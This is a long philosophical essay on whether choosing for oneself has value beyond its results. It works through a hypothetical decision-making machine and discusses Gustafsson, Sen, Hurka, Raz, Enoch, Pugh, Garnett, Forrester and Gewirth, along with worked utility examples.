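Gustafsson supports the condition about dominated options with an example from Amartya Sen. If you can already have a good car, you gain nothing that matters when the dealer also offers you a similar one with a defective gearbox. The parity condition relies on the idea that a person with only one option has no freedom of choice, however good that option is.

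Now suppose you can also get the insurance free. Rational people may disagree about buying insurance, since buying costs money and skipping is risky, but all of them must prefer free insurance to either. The conditions then rank the option sets like this:

{free} = {buy, skip, free} ≥ {buy, skip} > {buy}

Adding options can't make a set worse, and adding inferior options can't make it better, so {free} and {free, buy, skip} are equally good. For the first reason, {free, buy, skip} is also at least as good as {buy, skip}. And {buy, skip} is better than {buy} because rational people can disagree about which of the two options to prefer. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But each of these sets contains one option, so by parity neither can be better than the other, and the conditions therefore contradict each other.

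The problem also arises outside insurance. In Robert Sugden's example, there are three versions of a dental operation. One is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither drawback.

Gustafsson gives up the Value of Rational Diversity because it is the only condition that implies that some option sets offer better freedom of choice than others. Without it, we can say that all option sets equally lack this kind of value, and that having options is useful at most as a means to other things.

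A defender would have to drop something else. Sugden and Peter Jones, who published a similar paradox in 1982, attributed it to an ambiguity. People who value option sets may want sets that can satisfy many reasonable preferences or sets that call for a significant act of choice. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns if we combine these into one overall value. That seems right, but a defender could keep only one of them.

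Someone who wants sets of options that satisfy many preferences can reject parity, because free insurance suits everybody while compulsory insurance at full price suits only the cautious. An example from Sen also counts against parity. Suppose you could read any book you own one Sunday, and you choose *Cymbeline*. You would have been less free if someone had made you read either a matinee idol's reminiscences or *Cymbeline*, but Sen thinks it would be absurd to call you equally unfree in both cases.

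Gustafsson answers that neither order leaves you any choice, so Sen must mean a different freedom, the freedom to lead the life you would choose to lead. If so, dropping parity doesn't help explain why anyone refuses the choice machine. The machine hands Ruth *Cymbeline* every Sunday, so she has Sen's freedom in full.

Someone who values significant choices can reject the Harmlessness of Expansions instead. Whether to buy insurance is a significant choice, and adding an offer of free insurance makes that choice trivial. Gustafsson objects that the free insurance might be only slightly better than the alternatives. Suppose a significant choice is worth 5 for its own sake, and free insurance is better than everyone's next best option by 1. Offering it would then leave each person 4 worse off. As he says, it does seem strange that people should be worse off overall because they can have one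 more good thing.

But a defender can avoid this result by valuing the act of choosing instead of the option set. It is good to be brave in danger, but we don't do people a favour by adding dangers to their lives. Similarly, it might be good to make your own significant choices when you face them, even if it isn't good to face more of them. A defender who says this can agree with Gustafsson about option sets.

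Gustafsson also discusses a case from Giuliano Pontara in which one option set offers valuable freedom of choice, and another contains a single option that is slightly better than anything in the first. Assuming for the sake of argument that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, he finds it reasonable to prefer the first set, although the example is meant to make us prefer the second. Preferring the first set comes close to refusing an irrevocable machine that chooses slightly better than its user.

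The value of having options can't explain why anyone would refuse a machine they could switch off, though, because such a machine takes no options away. If Ruth cared only about having options, she would agree to the machine as long as it had an off switch.

### Being the one who chooses

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka treats agency as an ideal, which people realise by affecting the world and determining facts about it. On his view, someone with ten options can take the best one and also turn down the other nine and, in a phrase that Gustafsson quotes, "be responsible for the fact that no was said".

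This fits the revocable machine better. Suppose Ruth's firm has ten projects and she picks the footbridge. She has decided to build it and not to work on the car park or any of the other eight. If the machine picks the footbridge, she builds the same bridge, but she hasn't turned anything down.

Ruth decided that the machine would decide, but she didn't decide on the nine refusals themselves, and she may not even know that there was a car park. One might still say that she is responsible for all nine, because she could have switched the machine off. A minister is responsible in a similar way for a letter that officials send in the minister's name, even if the minister never opened the file and so didn't decide what the letter said.

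Gustafsson objects that Hurka's view counts too many refusals as valuable. Suppose you tell an employee that she can keep her salary or cut it to any lower figure she likes, with no pressure to do so. She can now say no to dozens of salaries every month, and it is hard to believe that this does her any good. Hurka had considered the worry that trivial options add nothing valuable, where a trivial option is one that doesn't affect the goals that structure a person's days or years. But a large pay cut would affect those goals a great deal. (In a later book, Hurka accepts that some gains in autonomy aren't worth seeking.)

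Gustafsson also argues more generally that bad options add nothing. If someone is offered free insurance, adding two other free policies that differ from it in no way worth caring about doesn't improve the choice. Making the two added policies worse, until one costs money and the other provides no cover, doesn't improve it either. So offering free insurance together with buying and skipping is no better than offering free insurance alone.

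Hurka's defenders could reply by counting only refusals of options that were worth taking. The employee then gains nothing from her pay cuts, while Ruth gains something by turning down the car park, a perfectly good project. But this reply violates the Harmlessness of Expansions again, because a splendid eleventh project would make her other refusals worthless. That is tolerable if the value lies in making the choices we face and we have no reason to seek more of them.

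People sometimes say that choosing is valuable because it exercises our reason. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* gives the good reply that reasoning is a mental activity and doesn't require real options. Even slaves can exercise their rational capacities. Ruth could compare the footbridge with the car park on the bus to work, decide which she preferred, and then find out what the machine had done. If this would satisfy her, she wanted to exercise her reason, and she can do that and still have the machine.

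Most football fans would still rather be the manager. If Ruth feels the same way about her life, she wants her verdict to settle what happens, which is close to Hurka's ideal. She could want this even if the machine always agreed with her.

### Governing a life

If every act of choosing had value for its own sake, Ruth would lose a little each time the machine picked her toothpaste, and she doesn't seem to. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains this better by describing autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. On this account, Ruth can let the machine pick her toothpaste and still be part author of her life, as long as she makes the major decisions herself.

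In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) borrows Raz's image of authorship and lists people whose lives lack it. One person stumbles into a career, another has lived in the only place that was ever open to him, and a third belongs to a cult and follows the leader's detailed rules exactly. Their lives may contain plenty of good things, but they don't shape those lives themselves.

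On this account, options matter because people need them to govern their own lives. *Autonomy and Options* describes Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but his remaining options are trivial, so he can't lead his life on his own terms. According to Gustafsson, Raz thinks it is valuable to choose when different kinds of reasons favour different options, provided the options are good enough. Ruth's choice between engineering and the boatyard easily meets this standard, but the choice of toothpaste doesn't.

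Gustafsson's paradox still applies to the claim that a single choice of career improves a person's freedom. But those who value governing one's life can assess the life as a whole, without claiming that one more choice makes it better.

Ruth's life with the machine is a hard case for Raz's image, because the course of her life follows her values closely but she doesn't decide it. Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, which you have about a matter to the extent that your own values and deep commitments determine it, from sovereignty, which is having the last word on it.

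Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, illustrates the difference with an example about dessert. He is deeply committed to a diet, but one evening he gives in and eats dessert. He is sovereign, because nobody made him eat it, but he acts against his own commitments. On another evening, his son takes the dessert away despite his protests. His life then fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

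The choice machine does what the son does, but all day and at Ruth's request. It gives her as much non-alienation as anyone could have, but whether it takes away her sovereignty depends on the switch.

| | Has several options | Makes the choices | Has the last word | Lives by her own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth without a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Ruth with a machine she can switch off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
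| Ruth with a machine she can't switch off | No | No | No | Yes |

The machine with a switch leaves Ruth both of the values Enoch distinguishes, so it looks ideal by this standard, but Enoch thinks autonomy involves something more. He imagines that he keeps kosher, has a weakness for bacon, and eats in a cafeteria whose owner knows that diners tend to take whatever is at eye level. The owner puts the bacon somewhere else. Enoch is still sovereign because he can take the bacon, and he lives by his commitments by not taking it, but he keeps kosher partly because of where the owner put it.

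Enoch thinks full autonomy requires that you live by your commitments because you decided to. He compares this to archery. When a skilled archer hits the bullseye by a fluke, we admire both the skill and the shot, but the archer hasn't achieved the goal of archery, which is to hit the bullseye through skill. Similarly, Ruth is working on a project she believes in, but she is working on it because the machine assigned her to it.

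Ruth chose the machine, so one could say that the footbridge is indirectly her doing, but only in the way that a bullseye is the doing of an archer who buys a guided arrow. The archer hits the target because of a good decision about which arrow to buy, rather than how to aim it.

Enoch says it would be fetishistic for an archer to accept a lower chance of hitting the target in order to have a better chance of hitting it through skill. A person who refuses the machine, and accepts a worse life in order to be the author of it, might seem fetishistic in the same way.

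The comparison can also help the person who refuses the machine. Enoch is talking about what archers should aim at when they shoot. If an archer turned down guided arrows, we wouldn't call that a fetish, because with guided arrows there would be no point in going to the range. Estrup's sick person only wants the cure. So it matters whether running a life is more like archery or getting well, and some parts of it are probably like one and some like the other.

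### Despots and committees

Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, defends the value of autonomy with a thought experiment similar to the choice machine. A wise and benevolent personal despot would run your affairs and make you happier than you could make yourself. The example comes from James Griffin, who wrote that even if he were convinced of this, "I shall want to go on being my own master". Pugh takes our reluctance to accept the despot as evidence that we value autonomy for its own sake, and that it is part of what makes a life go well.

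He thinks a life under the despot would still have some worth, since its pleasures would be good for the person living it. But he thinks good things contribute more to a life when the person achieves them by pursuing their own goals, because only then does the life really belong to that person.

The despot is a worse test of the wish to choose than the choice machine, because the despot aims at your happiness and might achieve it by changing your values. Someone could refuse the despot to protect their values but have no objection to a machine that served those values.

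Mikhail Valdman makes this criticism in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010). As Pugh reports it, Valdman thinks the argument conflates two things we might care about: making our own decisions, and having decisions that fit what matters most to us. To separate them, he imagines a committee of experts who know better than you do how to achieve your goals and live by your values. They don't tell you what to value, but they have the final say about what you do, and they overrule you when your reasoning would lead you away from what you want. Valdman thinks we should accept the committee, pointing out that we already let other people manage our money this way.

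The committee is almost the choice machine, but it interferes less. If Ruth was about to pick the footbridge for good reasons, it would let her. So if she accepted the committee and refused the machine, we could conclude that she wanted to keep making her good decisions but didn't mind losing the bad ones.

Pugh has two replies to Valdman. One is that with some goals, it matters how you achieve them. Suppose you want to play Rachmaninov's second concerto. If you only want to hit the right notes in the right order, you might as well download the ability, if that were possible. But if you want to play your own interpretation, you have to decide which phrases to bring out and how hard to press the keys. An expert who decided this for you would defeat your purpose, however good the performance was.

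Ruth's machine would have the same trouble with the concerto as with her apology to her brother, because the result she wants includes making some choices herself. This shows that choosing is part of many goals, but not that it matters when it isn't part of the goal. Pugh accepts that Valdman could keep the committee away from the piano and ask about everything else.

Pugh's other reply distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, from global autonomy, which means living by your own long-term plans and commitments. The committee takes away some local autonomy to protect your global autonomy. Pugh says we may well welcome this, but only because we value global autonomy, so the example doesn't show that autonomy lacks value. He compares this arrangement to a patient telling the doctor to do whatever seems best. The patient gives up one decision for the sake of commitments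 that matter more, and Pugh regards this as an exercise of autonomy.

This lets us keep the word "autonomy", but we accept most of what Valdman wanted. Global autonomy in this sense is very close to Enoch's non-alienation, and a perfect machine would give Ruth more of it than she could get by herself. If that were the autonomy she valued, she should accept the machine. To explain why she refuses, we need to say that local decisions have some value apart from the plans they serve.

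Enoch does say something like this. He reads Valdman as claiming that sovereignty has no value at all, and he disagrees. His main argument is a clip from the sitcom *Curb Your Enthusiasm*. He challenges anyone on Valdman's side to watch it and still insist that the hostess's autonomy is in no way compromised. Even if he is right about the hostess, it would take a further argument to show that Ruth loses anything when she knowingly hands over her say to a machine with no goals of its own.

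Valdman's evidence from money managers isn't strong either. People who hire a money manager usually choose which one, can fire them, and still decide what to spend the money on. Many of them also find managing money dull. We would learn more by asking whether they would let equally good experts choose their friends.

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) criticises autonomy for a different reason, arguing that we overrate it because we overrate our own reasoning. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, mistaking it for a sports drink, you should grab his arm, and she thinks many ordinary decisions involve similar mistakes. About a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She therefore wants the state to ban cigarettes, among other things, to help people achieve their own goals.

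Conly is defending laws that force people to do what is good for them, and Ruth's machine is voluntary. If the state may take away your cigarettes, it can hardly be wrong for you to ask a machine to do it. But Conly says that autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for the harm our mistakes do us, and it could still have some value for its own sake. So her argument is a good reason to accept a machine that would save you from lung cancer. It gives Ruth no reason to accept one that merely matches her own record, and not much reason to accept a better one if she seldom makes serious mistakes.

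Conly also thinks that people value liberty because they believe they are well suited to running their own lives. This may be true of many people, but it can't be true of someone who admits that the machine would run their life better and still refuses it.

### Choosing to stop choosing

Suppose Ruth accepts after all. She reads the terms, thinks about them for a month and signs without pressure from anyone. If her values include a quiet mind, the decision reflects them and seems clearly autonomous. Valdman's side could then argue that she chose her life with the machine and has lost nothing.

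Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that you can autonomously choose a life with less autonomy in it. In his example, someone who has always dreamt of serving in the army enlists in wartime. She can no longer leave her post, because the army shoots deserters, but this is the life she wanted. Using terms from Clare Chambers, Garnett says the soldier has second-order autonomy, because she chose this way of life, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. He thinks a fully self-authored life needs both.

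Garnett's main example is a wife who does whatever her husband wants because he wants it. She wears the clothes he prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She does all this gladly, nobody threatens her, and she could stop whenever she liked. Garnett thinks she is autonomous in choosing to defer, but that her husband still rules her life. In another case, a young man who longs to be an architect takes over the family farm because he believes he should obey his father. Garnett compares him to a novelist who decides to use somebody else's plot. The novelist made that decision but is less fully the author of the book.

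But Garnett's account of what goes wrong applies only partly to the choice machine. Deference, as he defines it, means treating another person's wants as weighty reasons in themselves, whatever they are. He distinguishes this from relying on an expert. Suppose your doctor recommends one medicine, and you then read on her screen that she hates you, chose it to harm you, and thinks a different one would be best. If you were relying on her expertise, you will take the other medicine, because you trusted her judgement and don't care what she wants.

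Garnett argues that deferring to someone else's will is enough to reduce a person's autonomy. Ruth's machine has no will for her to defer to. She follows it because it is right about her preferences, just as a sensible patient follows a good doctor, so Garnett's argument doesn't show that anyone rules her. He allows, though, that relying on someone's judgement could sometimes reduce autonomy too.

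His comparison with the novel may apply more widely than his definition. Suppose a novelist's editor supplies every turn of the plot, always picking the one the novelist would like best. The editor only wants the novelist to be pleased with the book. Most of us would still say the novelist didn't devise the plot, though this would be harder to say if the editor were an exact copy of the novelist. In this sense Ruth loses some authorship by using the machine, even if nobody rules her. But this argument rests on a metaphor, and Valdman could reply that a reader only wants a good book.

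Other philosophers also doubt that one free decision can make everything after it autonomous. An autonomous life could mean one in which a person keeps making their own decisions, or any life that a person autonomously chose. *Autonomy and Options* distinguishes these two ideas and finds both in Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy. Mill thought that such marriages put women in chains, but also that the women had entered them voluntarily. The paper argues that if autonomy is part of what makes a life go well, we should mean a life in which people keep deciding, because otherwise we would overlook what the women lost after the wedding.

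Autonomous people can still bind themselves. An ordinary marriage closes off many options, and making such commitments is one way people run their lives. But a spouse in an equal marriage has plenty left to decide, whereas signing up for the irrevocable machine would be Ruth's last decision.

A switch improves her position a good deal. Her acceptance is no longer a single past event, because she could withdraw it at any time. She keeps second-order autonomy as long as the switch works and she can still use it. She also keeps the final say, which many people may want for its own sake, apart from what Scanlon called symbolic value.

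But the switch doesn't give her back first-order autonomy. Garnett's deferential wife could stop deferring today, and Enoch could reach for the bacon. Both are free to take over, but something is still missing as long as they don't.

Ruth asked for the machine, which makes her case less troubling than the cafeteria. If Enoch had asked the owner to hide the bacon, we would probably admire his self-control. But the owner would have been carrying out a decision Enoch had already made, whereas Ruth has asked the machine to decide about the footbridge, the fish and the call to Tom for her.

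The value of the switch also depends on how Ruth uses it. Enoch stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, and Ruth's can vary too. If the machine proposed each decision and waited for her to agree, it would only be an adviser, and she would be choosing all day. If it stopped every New Year's Eve, showed her that year's decisions and asked whether to continue, she would make one considered choice a year about how her life was going. If it never stopped and she never thought about the switch, she would have the same power to take over but would govern very little of her life.

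Someone who wanted only the final say would be content with the machine that never stopped. Someone who wanted to govern their life might accept the New Year's Eve version, perhaps if it left a few large decisions to them. Someone who wanted to do the choosing themselves would accept only the adviser.

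## The objection of an agent that only optimises outcomes

An optimising agent would accept the adviser, the New Year's Eve machine or the machine that never stopped, depending only on which got the best results. It ranks outcomes and wants only the highest-ranked one, whoever or whatever brings it about. Otto, a hypothetical person like Ruth, runs a vaccination programme in a rural district. He wants only to get as many children as possible vaccinated. He doesn't mind whether he, his deputy or a machine plans the routes.

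Otto can't see why Ruth's refusal should impress anyone. He says that if she likes choosing, a good enough machine would take that into account along with everything else she likes.

### Counting the wish to choose

Suppose the job the machine would pick for Ruth is worth 10 to her, and the job she would pick herself is worth 8. Choosing for herself adds c, which is what choosing is worth to her apart from the job she ends up in. (Freundt and colleagues measured the same sort of quantity with lotteries.) Ruth gets 8 + c if she chooses and 10 if the machine does.

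If c = 3, she gets 11 by choosing, so a machine that served all her preferences would let her choose. If c = 1, she gets only 9, and the machine should decide. At c = 2, it makes no difference who decides.

The same calculation works for other decisions, and c can vary from one to the next.

| Decision | Machine's pick | Ruth's pick | Value of choosing, c | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
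| Job | 10 | 8 | 3 | Ruth chooses, 11 |
| Insurance | 6 | 5 | 0 | Machine chooses, 6 |
| Tom's present | 5 | 4 | 4 | Ruth chooses, 8 |
| Route to work | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Machine chooses, 2 |

If Ruth refuses the machine and makes all four decisions, she gets 25.5. If it makes all four, she gets 23. A machine that counts every preference splits the decisions between them and gets her 27. (Adding up the numbers like this assumes that giving up one decision doesn't change how much she cares about the others.)

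So it seems that Ruth can only lose by refusing the machine. If she cared enough about choosing, it would hand every decision back to her, and she would lose nothing by accepting it. Otto concludes that anyone who turns it down has misunderstood the offer, a conclusion that contradicts the premise that the refusal isn't a mistake.

Otto doesn't need to say that what Estrup calls a "taste for freedom" is unreasonable, because the machine would cater for it just as it would for a taste for sole.

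But the machine can't satisfy every version of Ruth's wish to choose. She may also want to settle for herself which decisions are hers, and the machine has already settled that by dividing them up. Similarly, a woman whose husband tells her she may see her friends whenever she likes may still object that it wasn't up to him. If Ruth minds this by more than 1.5, the difference between 27 with the machine and 25.5 without it, she does better to refuse. The machine can't fix the problem by switching itself off, because that would be its decision too.

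No machine could satisfy every preference of a person like this, and they would not be confused in turning one down. But I doubt that most people who refuse have anything so specific in mind, so the argument needs a more general reply.

### Results with and without the process

The more general reply is to restrict the machine to preferences about results, as the original thought experiment did. The machine then ignores Ruth's wish to choose and compares only the 10 and the 8.

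Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He distinguished culmination outcomes, which leave out the process that led to them, from comprehensive outcomes, which include it. For example, if the culmination outcome is that Ruth works on the footbridge, the comprehensive outcome also includes the fact that she picked it herself.

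One of Sen's examples is about a garden party. You would be delighted if the host made you take the most comfortable chair, but you wouldn't rush over and take it yourself. An observer who recorded only where people sat might think you didn't know what you wanted. Once the observer takes the process into account, your preferences make perfect sense, because being given the best chair and grabbing it are different outcomes. (For this decision, your c is negative.)

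Sen thought a theory of maximising behaviour could allow for such preferences, although economists would have to give up some of the regularities they usually expect in people's choices. His other reason for paying attention to the act of choosing was that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds, as Ruth had to with the boatyard.

The restricted machine ranks culmination outcomes, while Ruth ranks comprehensive ones. With c = 3, she compares 11 with 10 and sensibly refuses. Her refusal also shows that c is more than 2.

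Otto's objection helps the argument in one way. By definition, c is what choosing is worth to Ruth apart from its results, so anyone who says that her c is 3 grants that she values choosing for its own sake.

But once we restrict the choice machine, the preference theorist, who seemed to have no objection to it, can easily object that it leaves one of Ruth's preferences unsatisfied. Her refusal therefore gives us no reason to think that choice matters to a person's life in any way that preferences can't explain. Similarly, if someone turns down a perfect house inland because they love the sea, that doesn't show that anyone else should love it.

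A good enough outcome can also outweigh a preference of this kind. If the machine found Ruth a job worth 12, she would accept it, even with c = 3. This doesn't refute the argument, because people can value a thing for its own sake and still give it up for something better. But it makes the conclusion more modest than the phrase "the value of choice" might suggest.

Someone also has to decide which preferences are about results. On Sen's scheme, we could count nearly any choice as part of the outcome, as with Ruth's apology to her brother, and the restricted machine would then have very little to do.

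If we write too much into the description of an outcome, we can make nearly any behaviour look sensible. Estrup remarks that if he said he preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, people would think he was misusing the word "prefer". But a man who keeps paying to swap an apple for a pear, the pear for a plum and the plum for an apple could say that an apple he got by swapping is different from one he started with. To rule this out, we should include the process only where the person really cares about it, and we need evidence of this besides the behaviour we are trying to explain. Ruth could provide such evidence if, for example, she resented her firm assigning her a project she was about to ask for.

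### Removing the wish to choose

Otto also suggests that someone whose wish to choose keeps her out of the better job could get rid of the wish. The choice machine leaves Ruth's preferences unchanged only because we stipulated it. If her life goes better the more she gets what she wants, it isn't obvious why she should insist that the machine leave her preferences alone.

Imagine a surgeon who can replace her wish to choose with an equally strong wish that the machine choose for her. The jobs are still worth 10 and 8.

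| | Ruth chooses | The machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences now | 8 + 3 = 11 | 10 |
| By her preferences after the operation | 8 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

Ruth gets 11 if she keeps her wish and makes the choice, and 13 if she has the operation and then uses the machine. If the surgeon only removed the wish, she would get 10, so on these figures the surgeon has to put something in its place.

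Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines a much more thorough operation, in which minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that actually happens. Unlike the experience machine, which simulates a world that fits your desires, the desire machine changes your desires to fit the real world. Nothing frustrates you anymore, but you also have no motive to do anything, and you slide into what Forrester calls a "pitiable lethargy".

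The preference theorist's objection to Nozick's tank doesn't work here, because after the operation people really get what they want. A preference theory therefore implies that you should have the operation, but Forrester thinks you clearly shouldn't.

Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the tank is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too. One of their complaints is that desire theories imply we should adopt desires that are easily satisfied. For example, a man who wants to write a great novel will probably fail, but if he could bring himself to want only the experience of writing one, he could get into the tank and have what he wanted. On a desire theory, it seems he should change his desires and get in.

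The obvious defence is to judge a change of desires by the desires a person has beforehand. Ruth now values choosing for herself at 11 and the machine at 10, so she should refuse both the machine and the surgeon.

Forrester objects that this defence rules out too much. You tend to bring about what you want, so it becomes less likely to happen if you stop wanting it. Judged by your current desires, then, losing nearly any of them is a mistake, and children who want to be astronauts should never grow out of it.

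Judging by the desires a person has afterwards avoids this problem but leads to the case of the surgeon. Forrester imagines someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire is the better one to have when judged by that desire, so the tie can only be broken by the fact that woodworking is easier. But if desires are better when they are easier to satisfy, the best desire is for whatever is happening anyway.

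I think the first defence can be improved. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, describes Bernard Williams's distinction between two kinds of project. Some projects make us want to stay alive to complete them, such as giving our children a good start. Others matter to us only while we happen to be alive, such as eating at every three-star restaurant in France.

Similarly, some desires depend on our continuing to have them, while others don't. You want coffee tomorrow only if you still like it then, so nothing has gone wrong if you go off it overnight. But you want your daughter to be safe whether or not you go on caring about her, and you wouldn't take a pill that ended your worry by ending your love for her. The child's wish to be an astronaut is probably more like the wish for coffee.

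We could offer Ruth a pill whose only effect is to remove her wish to choose. If she wants to choose in the way she wants coffee, she has no reason to mind taking the pill. If she recoils from it as she would from the pill that stopped her loving her family, her present preferences also rule out the surgeon. She can say so without implying that nobody should ever change. People might well respond differently, and I don't know of any experiment that has tested this.

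This helps only before the operation. Suppose the surgeon mistakes Ruth for another patient and operates on her. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, points out that if you are going to want poetry for the rest of your life, permanently giving you pushpin, a children's game, instead does not make you better off. By the same reasoning, giving Ruth back her decisions would do her no good once she no longer wanted them. Most of us would still think something bad had happened to her.

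Some philosophers try to solve the problem of changing desires by counting only the desires a person would have if they were better informed or more rational. Heathwood calls these ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature. He doubts that they would stay fixed, since a fully informed person could still change their mind about what to want for its own sake. For example, an informed Ruth might want to make her own choices in March and be tired of making them by June.

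A different defence is based on how a person's desires fit together. Forrester lists some rules that coherent desires might follow, such as not wanting both something and its opposite, and not wanting something while wanting not to want it. A desire theorist could then approve of changes that make someone's present desires more coherent, and reject a sudden switch to a new set.

Ruth's wish to choose is tied to many other things she wants, including her wish to give Tom a present she has thought about and her pride in a bridge she fought for. Removing it would leave the others without support. But a man who spends twenty minutes on every menu, and hates himself for it, might become more coherent by losing the same wish. Estrup notes, though, that higher-order preferences have no natural stopping point, and the man might also wish he weren't so eager to lose the indecision he got from his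 father.

Forrester doubts that coherence can support this defence. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the desires they had at five, and nobody thinks that growing up was irrational. The defence also implies that Ruth should not have the operation, without denying that she would be better off afterwards, which is an awkward position for a desire theorist to take on her own interest. I would add that a surgeon could get round the rule against sudden leaps by reducing c from 3 to 0 in thirty small operations.

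Forrester's own solution weights each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth desiring. Suppose Ruth's new wish to have a machine choose for her has a weight of 0.3 and everything else has a weight of 1. The operation then gets her 10 + (0.3 × 3) = 10.9, less than the 11 she had before. The operation makes her worse off whenever the weight is below a third.

That would stop the surgeon, but we can use a low weight only if we already think it is better to want to choose than to want a machine to choose for you. Ruth's refusal was supposed to be evidence for something like that. What is fitting may also vary between agents. Forrester says it is fitting for a dog to desire dog food, but not for its owner. Perhaps it is fitting for Ruth to want to choose, but not for Otto.

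### An agent who never had the wish

Otto's c has always been zero, so nobody would need to operate on him. He cares how many children get vaccinated and doesn't care who plans the vaccinations. Is anything about him irrational?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't dictate what an agent should value. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) explains that a utility function gives higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers, and that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Someone with no money might assign 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to getting a million dollars and only 1,500 to getting three million. The theory takes those values as given, so that person should choose a certain million over an even chance of three million or nothing, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 750.

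The usual axioms only restrict how preferences fit together. Besides completeness and transitivity, there are two about gambles.

- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then the agent also prefers a gamble that offers A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Otto ranks every prospect by the expected number of vaccinated children. His preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as many as" is transitive. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of 900 vaccinated children and a one-third chance of 600 is as good to him as 800 for certain. Replacing an outcome of 800 with one of 900 in any gamble raises the expected number, so his preferences also satisfy independence.

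Ruth satisfies the same axioms with c = 3. We only have to describe her outcomes comprehensively and add 3 to the utility of those in which she does the choosing. The axioms permit any value of c, including a negative one.

Otto would be irrational to refuse the machine. Suppose it would reach more children than he would, whether the year is dry or wet. Accepting it then has a better outcome either way, so he should accept it according to the dominance principle of decision theory.

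Otto is therefore a counterexample to premise 5, which extends the argument to every rational agent. It doesn't matter that he is made up, because the counterexample only requires that his preferences make sense. The experiments on paying to choose also found many consistent people who behaved like him, at least for small stakes.

We might not recognise an agent like Otto, who cares only about outcomes, if we met one. Before the machine arrives, he plans routes that reach 800 children, and his deputy's would reach 600. If the deputy tried to take over, Otto would fight hard to keep control, because losing it would mean reaching 200 fewer children. Anyone watching would think he loved being in charge. But when a machine arrives that reaches 900, he hands over control, because keeping it would mean reaching 100 fewer. He might keep a switch in case the machine got worse, but he would give that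 up too if the machine needed the space for something more valuable than the insurance.

So people who hold on tightly to their decisions in ordinary life might have a c of 3 or a c of 0. To tell them apart, we have to offer them something that makes better decisions than they do, and convince them that it does.

### Whether being an agent commits Otto to valuing choice

Some philosophers would say that Otto is less consistent than he looks, because he values his own agency whether he knows it or not. Alan Gewirth argued something like this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his reasoning, which begins roughly as follows.

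1. Everyone who acts has a purpose and regards it as good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
2. Everyone who acts wants to succeed.
3. Nobody can generally succeed without freedom, which means controlling one's own behaviour by informed and unforced choice, and well-being, which includes life, health and the means to act.
4. So everyone who acts must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

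Gewirth went on to derive a right to freedom and well-being for all agents, but premise 5 would need only the first stage of his argument. Otto can't avoid that stage by saying he has no interest in morality, because *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* allows an agent to judge purposes by any standard, moral or not. For example, a burglar who thinks your television is worth stealing meets the first condition.

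But in this argument, freedom is a necessary good because agents need it to succeed, so its value is instrumental. The same reasoning would show that Otto must value food, since he needs that to succeed too. Even if every step is right, it doesn't follow that he values choosing for its own sake.

Regan argues that an agent needn't value freedom even as a means. His example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. If Baal cares only that certain human bodies take up certain postures at certain times, Zeke would be content for the high priests to move his body with electrodes in his brain.

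He would even have a reason to prefer the electrodes, because if he were free he might oversleep or lose heart, whereas the priests, we may assume, never let their attention wander. If he can't be both free and under their control, insisting on freedom would make the rituals less certain to be performed. Regan says he can reasonably want only to be able to choose the rituals if the priests ever stopped controlling him. Otto feels the same way about his route planning.

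The answer changes if Baal wants worship from people who have freely chosen to give it. Zeke then has to value his freedom, because a free choice is part of the outcome he wants. In Sen's terms, this Baal cares about comprehensive outcomes, while the other Baal cares only about culmination outcomes.

A defender of Gewirth might say that freedom is indivisible, so anyone who needs some of it must value all of it. Regan replies that the freedom to paint your house blue is different from the freedom to paint it orange, at least when freedom means freedom from other people's interference. Zeke, for example, has no use for the freedom to worship the rival god Marduk. When Regan presented the paper, some of his audience complained that he relied too much on zealots, but Gewirth's claim is about every rational agent, so one zealot is enough to refute it. Regan himself answered that he used extreme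 cases for clarity and that the problem went deeper.

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She thinks agents constitute themselves through their actions, becoming unified authors of what they do. She has also argued that things matter to us as reasons only because we can reflect on and endorse them, so anyone who values anything must value that capacity.

Otto could reply that the vaccinations matter because measles is dangerous, and that it would be just as dangerous if he had never endorsed anything. Even if he has to value his capacity to choose, he might not have to value using it, just as I can be glad that I am able to give first aid and still hope I never have to.

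Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, which tries to derive the requirements of rationality or morality from what it is to be an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, compares those requirements with the rules of chess, which bind you only if you have a reason to play. But if some requirements came with being an agent, and you couldn't help being an agent, they would bind you whatever you wanted.

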